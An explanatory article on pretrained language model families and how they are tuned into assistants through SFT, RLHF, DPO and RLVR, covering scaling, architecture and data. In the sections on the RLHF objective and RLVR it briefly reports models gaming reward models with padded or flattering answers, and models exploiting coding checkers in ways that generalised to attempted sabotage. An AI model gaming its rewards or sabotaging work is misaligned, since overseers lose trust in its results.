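# Pretrained language model families (GPT, Gopher, BLOOM, Pythia, LLaMA, Falcon, StableLM) and their use as starting points for RLHF

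## What a pretrained model is and how it is turned into an assistant

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start as pretrained models, which developers train further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. The best-known method for this further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

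The base model is the network after pretraining, before any training to follow instructions. All later training that changes how the model behaves is tuning, though most research papers call it post-training. Pretraining a large model costs millions of dollars, but a company or university group that wants an assistant can often tune a base model that another organisation has paid to pretrain. It has to choose which base model to use, and would like to know whether good tuning can make up for a weak one or whether pretraining has already determined most of the result.

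Base models come in families, which are sets of models from one developer that share a name, a recipe and most of their training data but differ in size or generation. OpenAI began the GPT family in 2018. DeepMind presented Gopher in 2021, and BigScience, a research workshop that the company Hugging Face coordinated, released BLOOM in 2022. Four more families followed in 2023: Pythia from the non-profit EleutherAI, LLaMA from Meta, Falcon from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and StableLM from Stability AI. Some of these are open-weight, meaning outsiders can download the trained network. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code.

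### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text. Common words are usually one token, and rare words are usually split into several. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* puts a trillion tokens of text at about 3 to 5 terabytes, so a token averages three to five bytes, or roughly three to five English letters. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine those probabilities.

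In pretraining, a program feeds the network real text and adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the token that actually comes next. It repeats this, often for 5 to 50 trillion tokens. To write text, the finished model draws the next token according to the probabilities it assigns, adds it to the passage and repeats.

The standard score for this skill is log-perplexity, the average negative log probability that a model gives to the next token of unseen text. Lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that each word is one token and that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.2 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.01 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms are 3.00, 1.61 and 4.61, which average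 3.07. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 21.5, roughly what a model would score if it chose among 21 or 22 equally likely tokens at each step. A model that gave "chocolate" 0.08 and matched the first on the other two words would have a log-perplexity of 2.38.

This number depends on the test text and on how each model cuts text into tokens, which complicates comparisons between models. Code, for example, is more predictable than conversation. A model with longer tokens has fewer of them to predict, but each is harder, so its average per token can look worse even when it predicts the whole passage just as well. Raschka notes that log-perplexity also does not measure success at tasks, though he finds it striking how well it still tracks what people think of a model in real use.

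How much computing a pretraining run takes follows from a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the number of arithmetic operations. Running one token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, another 4N. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 4.2 × 10²² operations. The same number of operations could train a model twice the size on half as many tokens, and developers have disagreed considerably about which works better. The rule leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the passage. In designs where each token passes through only part of the network, N counts only the parameters that a token uses.

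Many developers now end pretraining with a stage called mid-training, in which the model still predicts tokens, but on selected text such as mathematics, code or question-and-answer data. This makes the distinction between pretraining and tuning less clear, because a recent "base model" may have seen many worked answers before formal tuning began.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues whatever text it gets. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* shows this with the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued directly to the governor of Florida. Bush's name would have been a sufficient answer, but next-token prediction does not mark where an answer is complete.

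A base model may well respond to a question with more questions. This is a reasonable prediction because questions on the web often appear in quizzes, exam papers or lists of things other people have asked, where the next line is most likely another question. The model could also produce an advertisement, the kind of wrong answer found on forums, or an insult, since its training text contains plenty of each.

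Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute the problem to the training objective. Predicting the next token of a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and making the model larger does not by itself close the gap. Users can partly work around this by writing the start of a document in which the answer would naturally come next, such as several questions with their answers followed by the new question. This often works, which suggests that much of what an assistant needs is already in the base model and that tuning has to change its default behaviour. Researchers dispute how far this holds.

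### Supervised fine-tuning

Tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers to prompts. SFT works the same way as pretraining but uses different text. The model predicts the example answer token by token, and the program adjusts the parameters to make that answer more probable. The text now consists of instructions followed by good responses, with special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model learns from this to respond and then stop.

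Training a model to imitate example answers has weaknesses. A person or a stronger model has to write every example. The training also penalises good answers that are worded differently from the example, and it gives no information about which answers are bad. The usual measure of progress, how well the model predicts held-out examples, becomes unreliable too. Ouyang and colleagues found that this measure got worse after one pass through their data, but human ratings of the answers kept improving with further passes, so they trained for sixteen passes.

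### Comparisons and the reward model

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Developers therefore sample several answers from the model for each prompt and ask people to rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

A reward model learns from comparisons between answers to score new ones. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. So in RLHF, the choice of base model can affect both the model that writes the answers and the model that scores them.

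The step from comparisons to scores rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired contests. Each contestant has a strength, and the chance that one beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Let the strength of an answer be the exponential of its reward r, and let A and B be two answers to the prompt x. Then

P(A beats B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

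where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the parameters that make the labellers' actual choices most probable. For a pair in which they preferred A, this means minimising

loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, it predicts that people will prefer A about 82 percent of the time. The loss is 0.20 if the labeller preferred A and 1.70 if the labeller preferred B, in which case training moves the two scores closer together. A probabilistic loss suits the data because people disagree. The labellers trained by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons.

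Only differences between scores matter in this loss, so adding ten to every reward would not change it. A score can only be meaningfully compared with other scores from the same reward model on the same prompt. The pairs from one ranking also overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs for a prompt at once.

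### The RLHF objective

In the narrow sense that matters from here on, RLHF is reinforcement learning that raises the reward model's score of the answers a language model gives. Pushing on that score alone goes wrong. The reward model is an estimate from a limited number of comparisons, and hard enough optimisation will turn up answers that it rates highly and people would not, such as padded or flattering ones. The objective therefore has a second part:

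maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, x is a prompt and y is an answer π gives to x. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, which penalises the tuned model for moving its answer probabilities away from those of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] over the answers π gives, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

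For example, suppose the starting model gives only two answers, each half the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. Leaving the model unchanged gives a total (average reward minus β times divergence) of 0.5. Always choosing the better answer gives a reward of 1 with a divergence of 0.69, so the total at β = 0.5 is 0.65. Choosing it 90% of the time gives an average reward of 0.9 with a divergence of 0.37, for a higher total of 0.72. At β = 0.1, always choosing the better answer gives the higher total.

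The penalty also ties the outcome to the starting model in a way that bears directly on the choice of base. To make an answer near-certain costs about 6.9β if the starting model gave it one chance in a thousand, and about 20.7β if it gave it one in a billion. Good answers that were already fairly likely are cheap to promote. (The objective has an exact solution, which reweights the starting model's own answers according to their reward.)

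In practice π₀ is usually the model after SFT, not the raw base model, as it was for Ouyang and colleagues. They also tried a third term that rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well, to limit the damage RLHF was doing to other skills.

### PPO, rejection sampling and DPO

Most early RLHF optimized this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, describe the loop that all such algorithms share: the model generates answers, something scores them, an update shifts the parameters towards higher scores, and the updated model generates the next batch. PPO also uses another network, the value model, to predict the score. The update makes an answer's tokens more probable if the answer scores better than predicted, and less probable if it scores worse.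 PPO's distinctive feature is a limit on each step. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction since the batch was generated, commonly 20 percent, the algorithm stops rewarding further movement in that direction, because answers from the old model are poor evidence about a model that has changed a lot.

PPO takes a lot of computing resources to run. A typical set-up holds four networks at once: the model being trained, a frozen copy of it from before training, the reward model and the value model. Much of the computation goes into generating answers.

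Rejection sampling is much simpler. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer uses the best one as an SFT example. Several rounds of this can change a model's behavior considerably. However, the model learns only from its own best answers, so if all its answers to a prompt are poor, it trains on a poor example unless the developer discards it.

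Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model or sampling loop. The idea is to run the RLHF objective backwards. Every reward function has a best model under the objective, and so any model π is the best one for some reward function. That reward is β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put this into the Bradley–Terry loss, and the prompt term cancels, because both answers share it:

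loss = −log σ( β log[ π(A|x) / π₀(A|x) ] − β log[ π(B|x) / π₀(B|x) ] )

In DPO, the language model thus acts as its own reward model. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured against the starting model's. DPO needs two networks instead of four and behaves much like ordinary supervised training, which is probably why groups without large clusters adopted it so quickly. However, plain DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, perhaps written by quite different models, and not on new answers from the model being trained.

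### Replacing the reward model with a checker

Some tasks can be scored without asking what people prefer. A mathematics problem may have a known answer, and code can be run against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that dates from 2024, keeps the loop of sampling, scoring and updating but uses a program to check the answer. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to Raschka, RLVR received most of the field's attention in 2025 and 2026.

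A checker does not drift or reward flattery, as a learned reward model might, but it can still have flaws that a model can exploit. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to exploit the scoring in realistic coding environments, and this generalised to wider misbehaviour, including attempted sabotage. No program can check whether a letter of condolence is good, so developers who use RLVR generally use preference methods as well.

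RLVR also depends on the base model. A common algorithm for it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the value model and instead compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the base model must already solve some problems occasionally for training to work.

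### What could show that the base model matters

Many practitioners think the choice of base model matters a great deal. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and tuning lets the model access it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many other techniques in modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing what comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Common tools leave the choice of base model to the user. Zhang and colleagues list the base model's suitability for reinforcement learning as one of four things to settle before a run, but they credit none of the fourteen training frameworks they compare with a concrete mechanism for managing it.

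Testing the practitioners' view requires several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others. Developers usually report which base model, data and algorithm they used, and the final scores. They seldom report how the same tuning would have worked on another base model, so their reports cannot separate the effect of the base model from that of the tuning.

Controlled experiments can show how the base model affects the result of tuning. Researchers may apply one tuning method to several base models, so that any difference in outcome comes from the base models, but these usually differ in size, data and design all at once. Changing one thing in pretraining and keeping the tuning fixed isolates the cause much better. Because repeated pretraining is expensive, researchers mostly do this with small models, and a result at a billion parameters may not hold at several hundred billion.

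Statistical comparisons cover many released models, including large ones, but they show only correlations. If the best assistants turn out to be built on strong base models, one reason could be that developers who can afford good pretraining can also afford good tuning.

Finally, researchers have studied the limits of what tuning can do, through tests and some theory. The tests often use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a base model has a 10 percent chance of solving each problem on each independent try, its pass@1 is 10 percent, its pass@10 is about 65 percent, and its pass@100 is nearly 100 percent. A tuned model that always solves these problems on the first try scores ten times higher at k = 1 but about the same at k = 100.

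## Size, training length and design of the seven families

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters and was pretrained on 300 billion tokens. Stability AI's StableLM 2 1.6B (2024) has less than a hundredth as many parameters but was pretrained on nearly seven times as many tokens. Between the two releases, developers changed their minds about how to divide a given amount of computing between model size and training data. The table below includes Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 successor to Gopher, because it prompted that change. Sizes and token counts come from the developers' technical reports (B is billion, T is trillion), and the last column estimates training compute (C) from parameters (N) and tokens (D) using the rule C ≈ 6ND.

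| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175B | 300B | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280B | 300B | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70B | 1.4T | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176B | 366B | 2.1 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Pythia-12B | 2023 | 12B | 300B | 25 | 2.2 × 10²² |
| LLaMA-7B | 2023 | 6.7B | 1.0T | 149 | 4.0 × 10²² |
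| LLaMA-13B | 2023 | 13B | 1.0T | 77 | 7.8 × 10²² |
| LLaMA-65B | 2023 | 65.2B | 1.4T | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70B | 2.0T | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8B | about 15T | about 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405B | 15.6T | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Falcon-7B | 2023 | 7B | 1.5T | 214 | 6.3 × 10²² |
| Falcon-40B | 2023 | 40B | 1.0T | 25 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Falcon-180B | 2023 | 180B | 3.5T | 19 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
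| StableLM 2 1.6B | 2024 | 1.64B | 2.0T | about 1,200 | 2.0 × 10²² |

Training GPT-3 took 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took 5.0 × 10²³. LLaMA-65B has less than a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took slightly more operations, 5.5 × 10²³, because Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Falcon-180B is about the size of GPT-3, but training it on 3.5 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, twelve times GPT-3's total.

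These totals are estimates, though fairly good ones. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports 43,500 petaflop-days for Falcon-180B. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so Falcon-180B took 3.76 × 10²⁴ operations. Published counts for Gopher vary more. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), for example, lists 5.46 × 10²³ because it counts 325 billion training tokens. These differences hardly matter here, since the largest total in the table is nearly two thousand times the smallest.

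Most families also include smaller models that the table leaves out. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes eight sizes of GPT-3, starting at 125 million parameters, and *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) describes six sizes of Gopher, starting at 44 million.

The GPT rows end with GPT-3 because OpenAI stopped publishing these figures. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and compute used, and how it built the dataset and trained the model, citing competition and safety. It has disclosed little more about its flagship models since, although in 2026 it published a record of its base models' log-perplexity.

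### The Chinchilla experiment

GPT-3 and Gopher are very large for the amount of text they were trained on. This matched the best advice at the time, from a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should build a model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind re-examined this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

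They estimated the best trade-off in several ways. They trained models of various sizes, each with four different lengths of run, and noted which had the lowest loss (here, log-perplexity) at each amount of computing. They also fixed the computing at nine levels, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and varied the model size at each level. Loss was high for very small models, which have too little capacity, and for very large ones, which get through too little text before the budget runs out. There was a clear minimum in between. Finally, they fitted a formula to the results:

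L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for limited size and the third is the penalty for limited training. With a fixed budget, D equals C/6N, so a larger model reduces one penalty and raises the other. The total is lowest where

αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ

If α and β are equal, this simplifies to D/N = (B/A)^(1/α). The ratio doesn't depend on the budget, so the best number of tokens per parameter is the same for small and large models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that the well-known ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best when α is about 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A.

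All the methods indicated that model size and training text should grow in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a model should therefore have about 3.2 times the parameters and train on about 3.2 times the tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter (D = 20N), training compute is C = 120N², so the best model size is the square root of C/120. By this rule, GPT-3's compute budget would have suited a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters should have been trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as OpenAI used.

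Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually during training, which reduces the loss further. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and treated the loss partway through a run as the result of a shorter run. A shorter run with its own schedule would have reached a lower loss. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best trade-off between model size and training data shifts slightly with scale.

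DeepMind calculated that training Gopher took 5.76 × 10²³ operations, for which the square-root rule gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It then tested this prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent, Gopher 60.0 percent and GPT-3 43.9 percent. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 subjects and lower in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent.

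The comparison is imperfect. DeepMind also changed the algorithm that adjusts the parameters and slightly changed the tokenizer. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some test material, and Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on the pure prediction tests. They also had only two large runs to compare. Still, these details seem unlikely to explain such a wide and consistent lead.

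Chinchilla's better pretraining made it more truthful than Gopher, an improvement developers often seek through tuning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6 percent and Gopher 29.5 percent without any example answers in the prompt. Better pretraining did not reduce toxicity, however. A classifier gave unprompted text from Chinchilla an average toxicity score of 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher.

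The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is not always 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality data. Meta's experiments gave a higher ratio. For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calculates an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. At large budgets, loss also changes less with model size near the optimum, so a somewhat larger or smaller model performs almost as well, and Meta chose 405 billion parameters.

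### Training past the optimum

The Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a given amount of training compute but doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) designed Meta's models around that later use. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the finished model, so running a model takes more total compute than training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For GPT-3 that is 900 billion tokens, which a popular service can process fairly quickly. Training a smaller model for longer takes extra compute once, but the model then uses less compute on every token it processes.

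Small models keep improving when trained on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The rule would give a 10-billion-parameter model 200 billion tokens, but Touvron and colleagues found that their 7B model was still improving after a trillion. For the next generation, described in *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) doubled the training text to 2 trillion tokens and saw no sign of saturation. Meta kept its largest Llama 3 model near the calculated optimum but trained the 8B model on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, which took more operations than training Gopher.

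StableLM 2 1.6B was trained on almost as many tokens per parameter, about 1,200. In *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report*, Bellagente, Tow and colleagues (2024) emphasise the model's small size and measure its speed on small devices, including 71 tokens a second on an Apple M2 chip. Low running costs were therefore probably the main consideration here too. They estimate that the training run would have cost about $322,000 at cloud prices. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls such models "deliberately overtrained", which only means that a larger model would have made better use of the same training budget.

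Small, long-trained models also need fewer computing resources to tune. PPO typically holds four networks in memory at once, so any saving on the base model is repeated across several networks. LLaMA-13B can run on a single graphics processor (GPU) of a type already several years old in 2023. This helps explain why university groups that could not have worked with a 175-billion-parameter model readily adopted LLaMA.

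The largest open models were slower to adopt DeepMind's new rule. BigScience had planned to train BLOOM for one pass through its corpus of 341 billion tokens. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team added 25 billion tokens of repeated text after DeepMind's results appeared during training, which raised the ratio from 1.9 to 2.1 tokens per parameter. Falcon-180B, a year later, was the first publicly documented model of GPT-3's size to follow the rule.

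### LLaMA-13B against GPT-3

Touvron and colleagues reported that LLaMA-13B outperforms GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 has thirteen times as many parameters and took four times as many operations to train. Both models have scores on seven tests of common-sense reasoning, and LLaMA-13B leads on five. Its largest lead is on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where it scores 78.1 percent to GPT-3's 60.5. Its other four leads range from 0.3 to 6 points, and GPT-3 leads by about a point on the other two tests.

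LLaMA-13B leads GPT-3 by an average of 3.7 points on the seven tests, but by only 1.4 without BoolQ. Meta also took GPT-3's scores from OpenAI's paper, so the prompts may have differed. It is fair to call LLaMA-13B roughly level with GPT-3 and often slightly better, which is still remarkable for a model that takes so much less compute to run. The comparison can't show how much of this came from longer training and how much from three years of progress in data and design.

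LLaMA-65B scores about four points lower than Chinchilla on MMLU, although the two models are close in size, training tokens and training compute. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the small share of books and academic papers in LLaMA's training data.

### Attention and position

All seven families use the transformer, a network that represents each token as a list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The network computes three more lists for every token, called the query, key and value. It compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. Each layer runs many of these attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. A feed-forward step then processes each token separately.

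The families vary this scheme in small ways, mostly to make training more stable or to make models cheaper to train and run. There is little evidence that these variations make the models much better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes Meta's gains mainly to better data and larger scale, and Almazrouei and colleagues chose Falcon's design for speed because they considered data far more important to quality.

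Attention alone does not account for word order, so most designs add information about position. GPT-3, like GPT-2, learns a separate list of numbers for each position and adds it to the token's own list. It has 2,048 positions, so its input can be at most 2,048 tokens long. Gopher instead uses relative positions, which encode the distance between two tokens. This let Rae and colleagues use it on passages longer than those it was trained on, which helped with articles and books.

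BLOOM uses a simpler method, ALiBi (attention with linear biases). It subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens, at a rate that differs between heads. BLOOM's largest version has 112 heads per layer, with rates from about 0.95 per token of distance down to 1/256. Over a distance of 100 tokens, the head with the highest rate subtracts 95, which leaves the earlier token with almost no weight. The head with the lowest rate subtracts 0.39, which reduces the token's weight by about a third relative to an adjacent token.

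Pythia, LLaMA, Falcon and StableLM use rotary encoding, which groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. A query at position m turns by mθ and a key at position n by nθ, so position affects their comparison only through the difference, (m − n)θ. The angle θ varies from pair to pair. Meta slowed the rotations for Llama 3 to support longer passages, and StableLM 2 rotates only the first quarter of the numbers in each head to save time.

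The evidence on which method is best is contradictory. Le Scao and colleagues found that ALiBi gave better results than both learned and rotary positions. For Falcon, Almazrouei and colleagues found that rotary positions did slightly better than ALiBi at 1 billion parameters, with an average accuracy of 50.0 percent against 49.2, and equally well at 3 billion. The gap at 1 billion was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Both teams experimented on small models, so neither result is strong evidence about models a hundred times larger.

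In some GPT-3 layers, attention covers only nearby tokens, a restriction that later families dropped. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), which reports BLOOM's design experiments, explains that this restriction saves almost no computation above 100 billion parameters, where most of the computation is in the feed-forward layers.

### Sharing keys and values

When a model generates text, it caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This cache can become very large. Multi-query attention shrinks it by having all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, although each head keeps its own queries. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which each group of heads shares a set.

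Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers of 128 heads, each working with 128 numbers. If every head had its own keys and values, at two bytes per number, the cache would take about 8.3 megabytes per token. Meta divides the heads into eight groups that share keys and values, which reduces the cache to 0.5 megabytes per token. For the longest input the model accepts, about 131,000 tokens, the cache takes 68 gigabytes instead of about 1.1 terabytes. The GPUs Meta used to train the model have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

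Sharing keys and values between heads seems to reduce quality only slightly. In Falcon's tests with 3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 54.4 percent with separate keys and values, 54.6 with eight groups and 52.7 with a single shared set, differences that chance could explain. Falcon-7B uses a single set and the larger Falcons use eight groups, partly because a model split across eight GPUs can keep one group on each. Meta adopted grouping for the larger Llama 2 models and all of Llama 3. GPT-3, BLOOM, Pythia and the first LLaMA keep separate keys and values for every head. A smaller cache also reduces the GPU time RLHF needs, because a GPU can generate more answers at once.

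### Normalisation and feed-forward steps

Numbers can grow or shrink out of control as they pass through dozens of layers, so transformers rescale them repeatedly. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Gopher and LLaMA use, leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, which takes less computing:

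xᵢ → gᵢ xᵢ / √(average of x²)

Here gᵢ is a learned scale. StableLM 2 otherwise resembles LLaMA but went back to LayerNorm.

BLOOM has an extra LayerNorm at the start of the network. The team had found that it made a trial run with 104 billion parameters much more stable, although in smaller tests it made the model worse at tasks with no examples in the prompt. The trial used a number format with a narrow range, which researchers later blamed for many such instabilities, and the final run used a format with a wider range. Le Scao and colleagues concede that the extra layer may therefore have been unnecessary.

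The feed-forward step also varies between families. LLaMA uses a version called SwiGLU to improve performance. Falcon's developers tested SwiGLU but rejected it because it takes more memory and showed no clear benefit. Falcon and Pythia run attention and the feed-forward step in parallel, which reduces communication between GPUs.

### Tokenizers

The tokenizer determines how a model divides text, and the main choice is the size of the vocabulary. Gopher and the first two LLaMA generations have vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, StableLM 2 about 100,000, Llama 3 128,000 and BLOOM 250,680. A larger vocabulary covers more text per token, so the same number of operations processes more text, but it also takes up more parameters. The largest BLOOM model uses about 3.6 billion parameters, or 2 percent of its total, to represent its vocabulary. In the smallest, which has 559 million parameters,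 the vocabulary takes up 46 percent.

BigScience accepted this because BLOOM covers 46 human languages, and a tokenizer built for English breaks words in many of the others into fragments. The team aimed to use at most 10 percent more tokens per word than a tokenizer made for a single language. BLOOM's tokenizer used 9 percent more for Hindi, 13 percent more for Arabic and 11 percent fewer for French.

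Meta enlarged Llama 3's vocabulary partly for other languages, but the change also raised the average length of an English token from 3.17 characters to 3.94. Fifteen trillion Llama 3 tokens therefore contain about a quarter more English text than 15 trillion Llama 2 tokens would, and token counts are only roughly comparable across families. LLaMA splits every number into single digits, while BLOOM's developers chose not to treat digits specially because doing so caused problems in Arabic and in code.

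### Pythia as a research suite

EleutherAI made Pythia for researchers studying how language models develop during training and how this changes with size. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) found in *Pythia* that no existing suite of released models, including BLOOM, combined public data, a known training order and a consistent design across sizes.

Pythia consists of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size comes in two versions, one trained on EleutherAI's text collection, the Pile, and one on a copy without near-duplicate documents. The eight models in each set trained on the same text in the same order, for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the parameters) of every model: one before training, ten during the first 512 steps, when models change fastest, and one every 1,000 steps. Researchers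 can reconstruct exactly which text a model had trained on by any checkpoint.

Researchers can also go back to a checkpoint, change the remaining training text and train again. Biderman and colleagues did this to make most pronouns feminine in the last 7 or 21 percent of training, and a measure of gender bias fell. Models often do better on questions about terms that were frequent in their training text, and Biderman and colleagues also used the checkpoints to find out when this connection appears. In Pythia it appeared only after about 45 percent of training, and mostly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

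EleutherAI made some compromises to keep the Pythia models consistent. For example, it used the same number of tokens per step for every size and a layer design that other developers advised against for small models. To its surprise, the models still performed about as well as others of the same size and period. Their small scale is a more serious limitation. Training Llama 3.1 405B took more than 1,700 times as many operations as training the largest Pythia model, and the results on term frequency show that a pattern can be largely absent in models below a certain size.

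## What the models were trained on

The developers of Llama 3 and Falcon both concluded that data mattered more to quality than the details of model design. All seven families were trained partly on web pages, usually from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites collected since 2008. Their developers cleaned these pages differently and added different amounts of curated text, meaning text chosen for its quality, such as books, research papers and code.

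In the table, general web text covers crawled pages and pages linked from Reddit, but not Wikipedia or news collections. GPT-3 and Gopher were each trained on 300 billion tokens sampled from the totals shown.

| Training text | Family | Tokens | General web text | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's mix | GPT | 499B | 82% | Mostly English |
| MassiveText | Gopher | 2.35T | 58% | 99% English |
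| The Pile | Pythia | 334B | 28% | Mostly English |
| ROOTS | BLOOM | 341B | 38%, plus chosen websites | 46 natural, 13 programming |
| LLaMA's mix | LLaMA | 1.4T | 82% | Mostly English |
| Falcon-180B's mix | Falcon | 3.5T | 84% | Mostly English |
| StableLM 2's mix | StableLM | 2.0T | 75% | English and six other European languages |

For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues began with 41 monthly web crawls from 2016 to 2019. They kept the pages that most resembled reference collections of good writing, which cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They then added WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit), English Wikipedia and two collections of books that they describe only as "internet-based". They sampled some sources out of proportion to their size, accepting a little overfitting in exchange for better text. Wikipedia made up 0.6 percent of the available tokens but 3 percent of those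 used in training. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered crawl.

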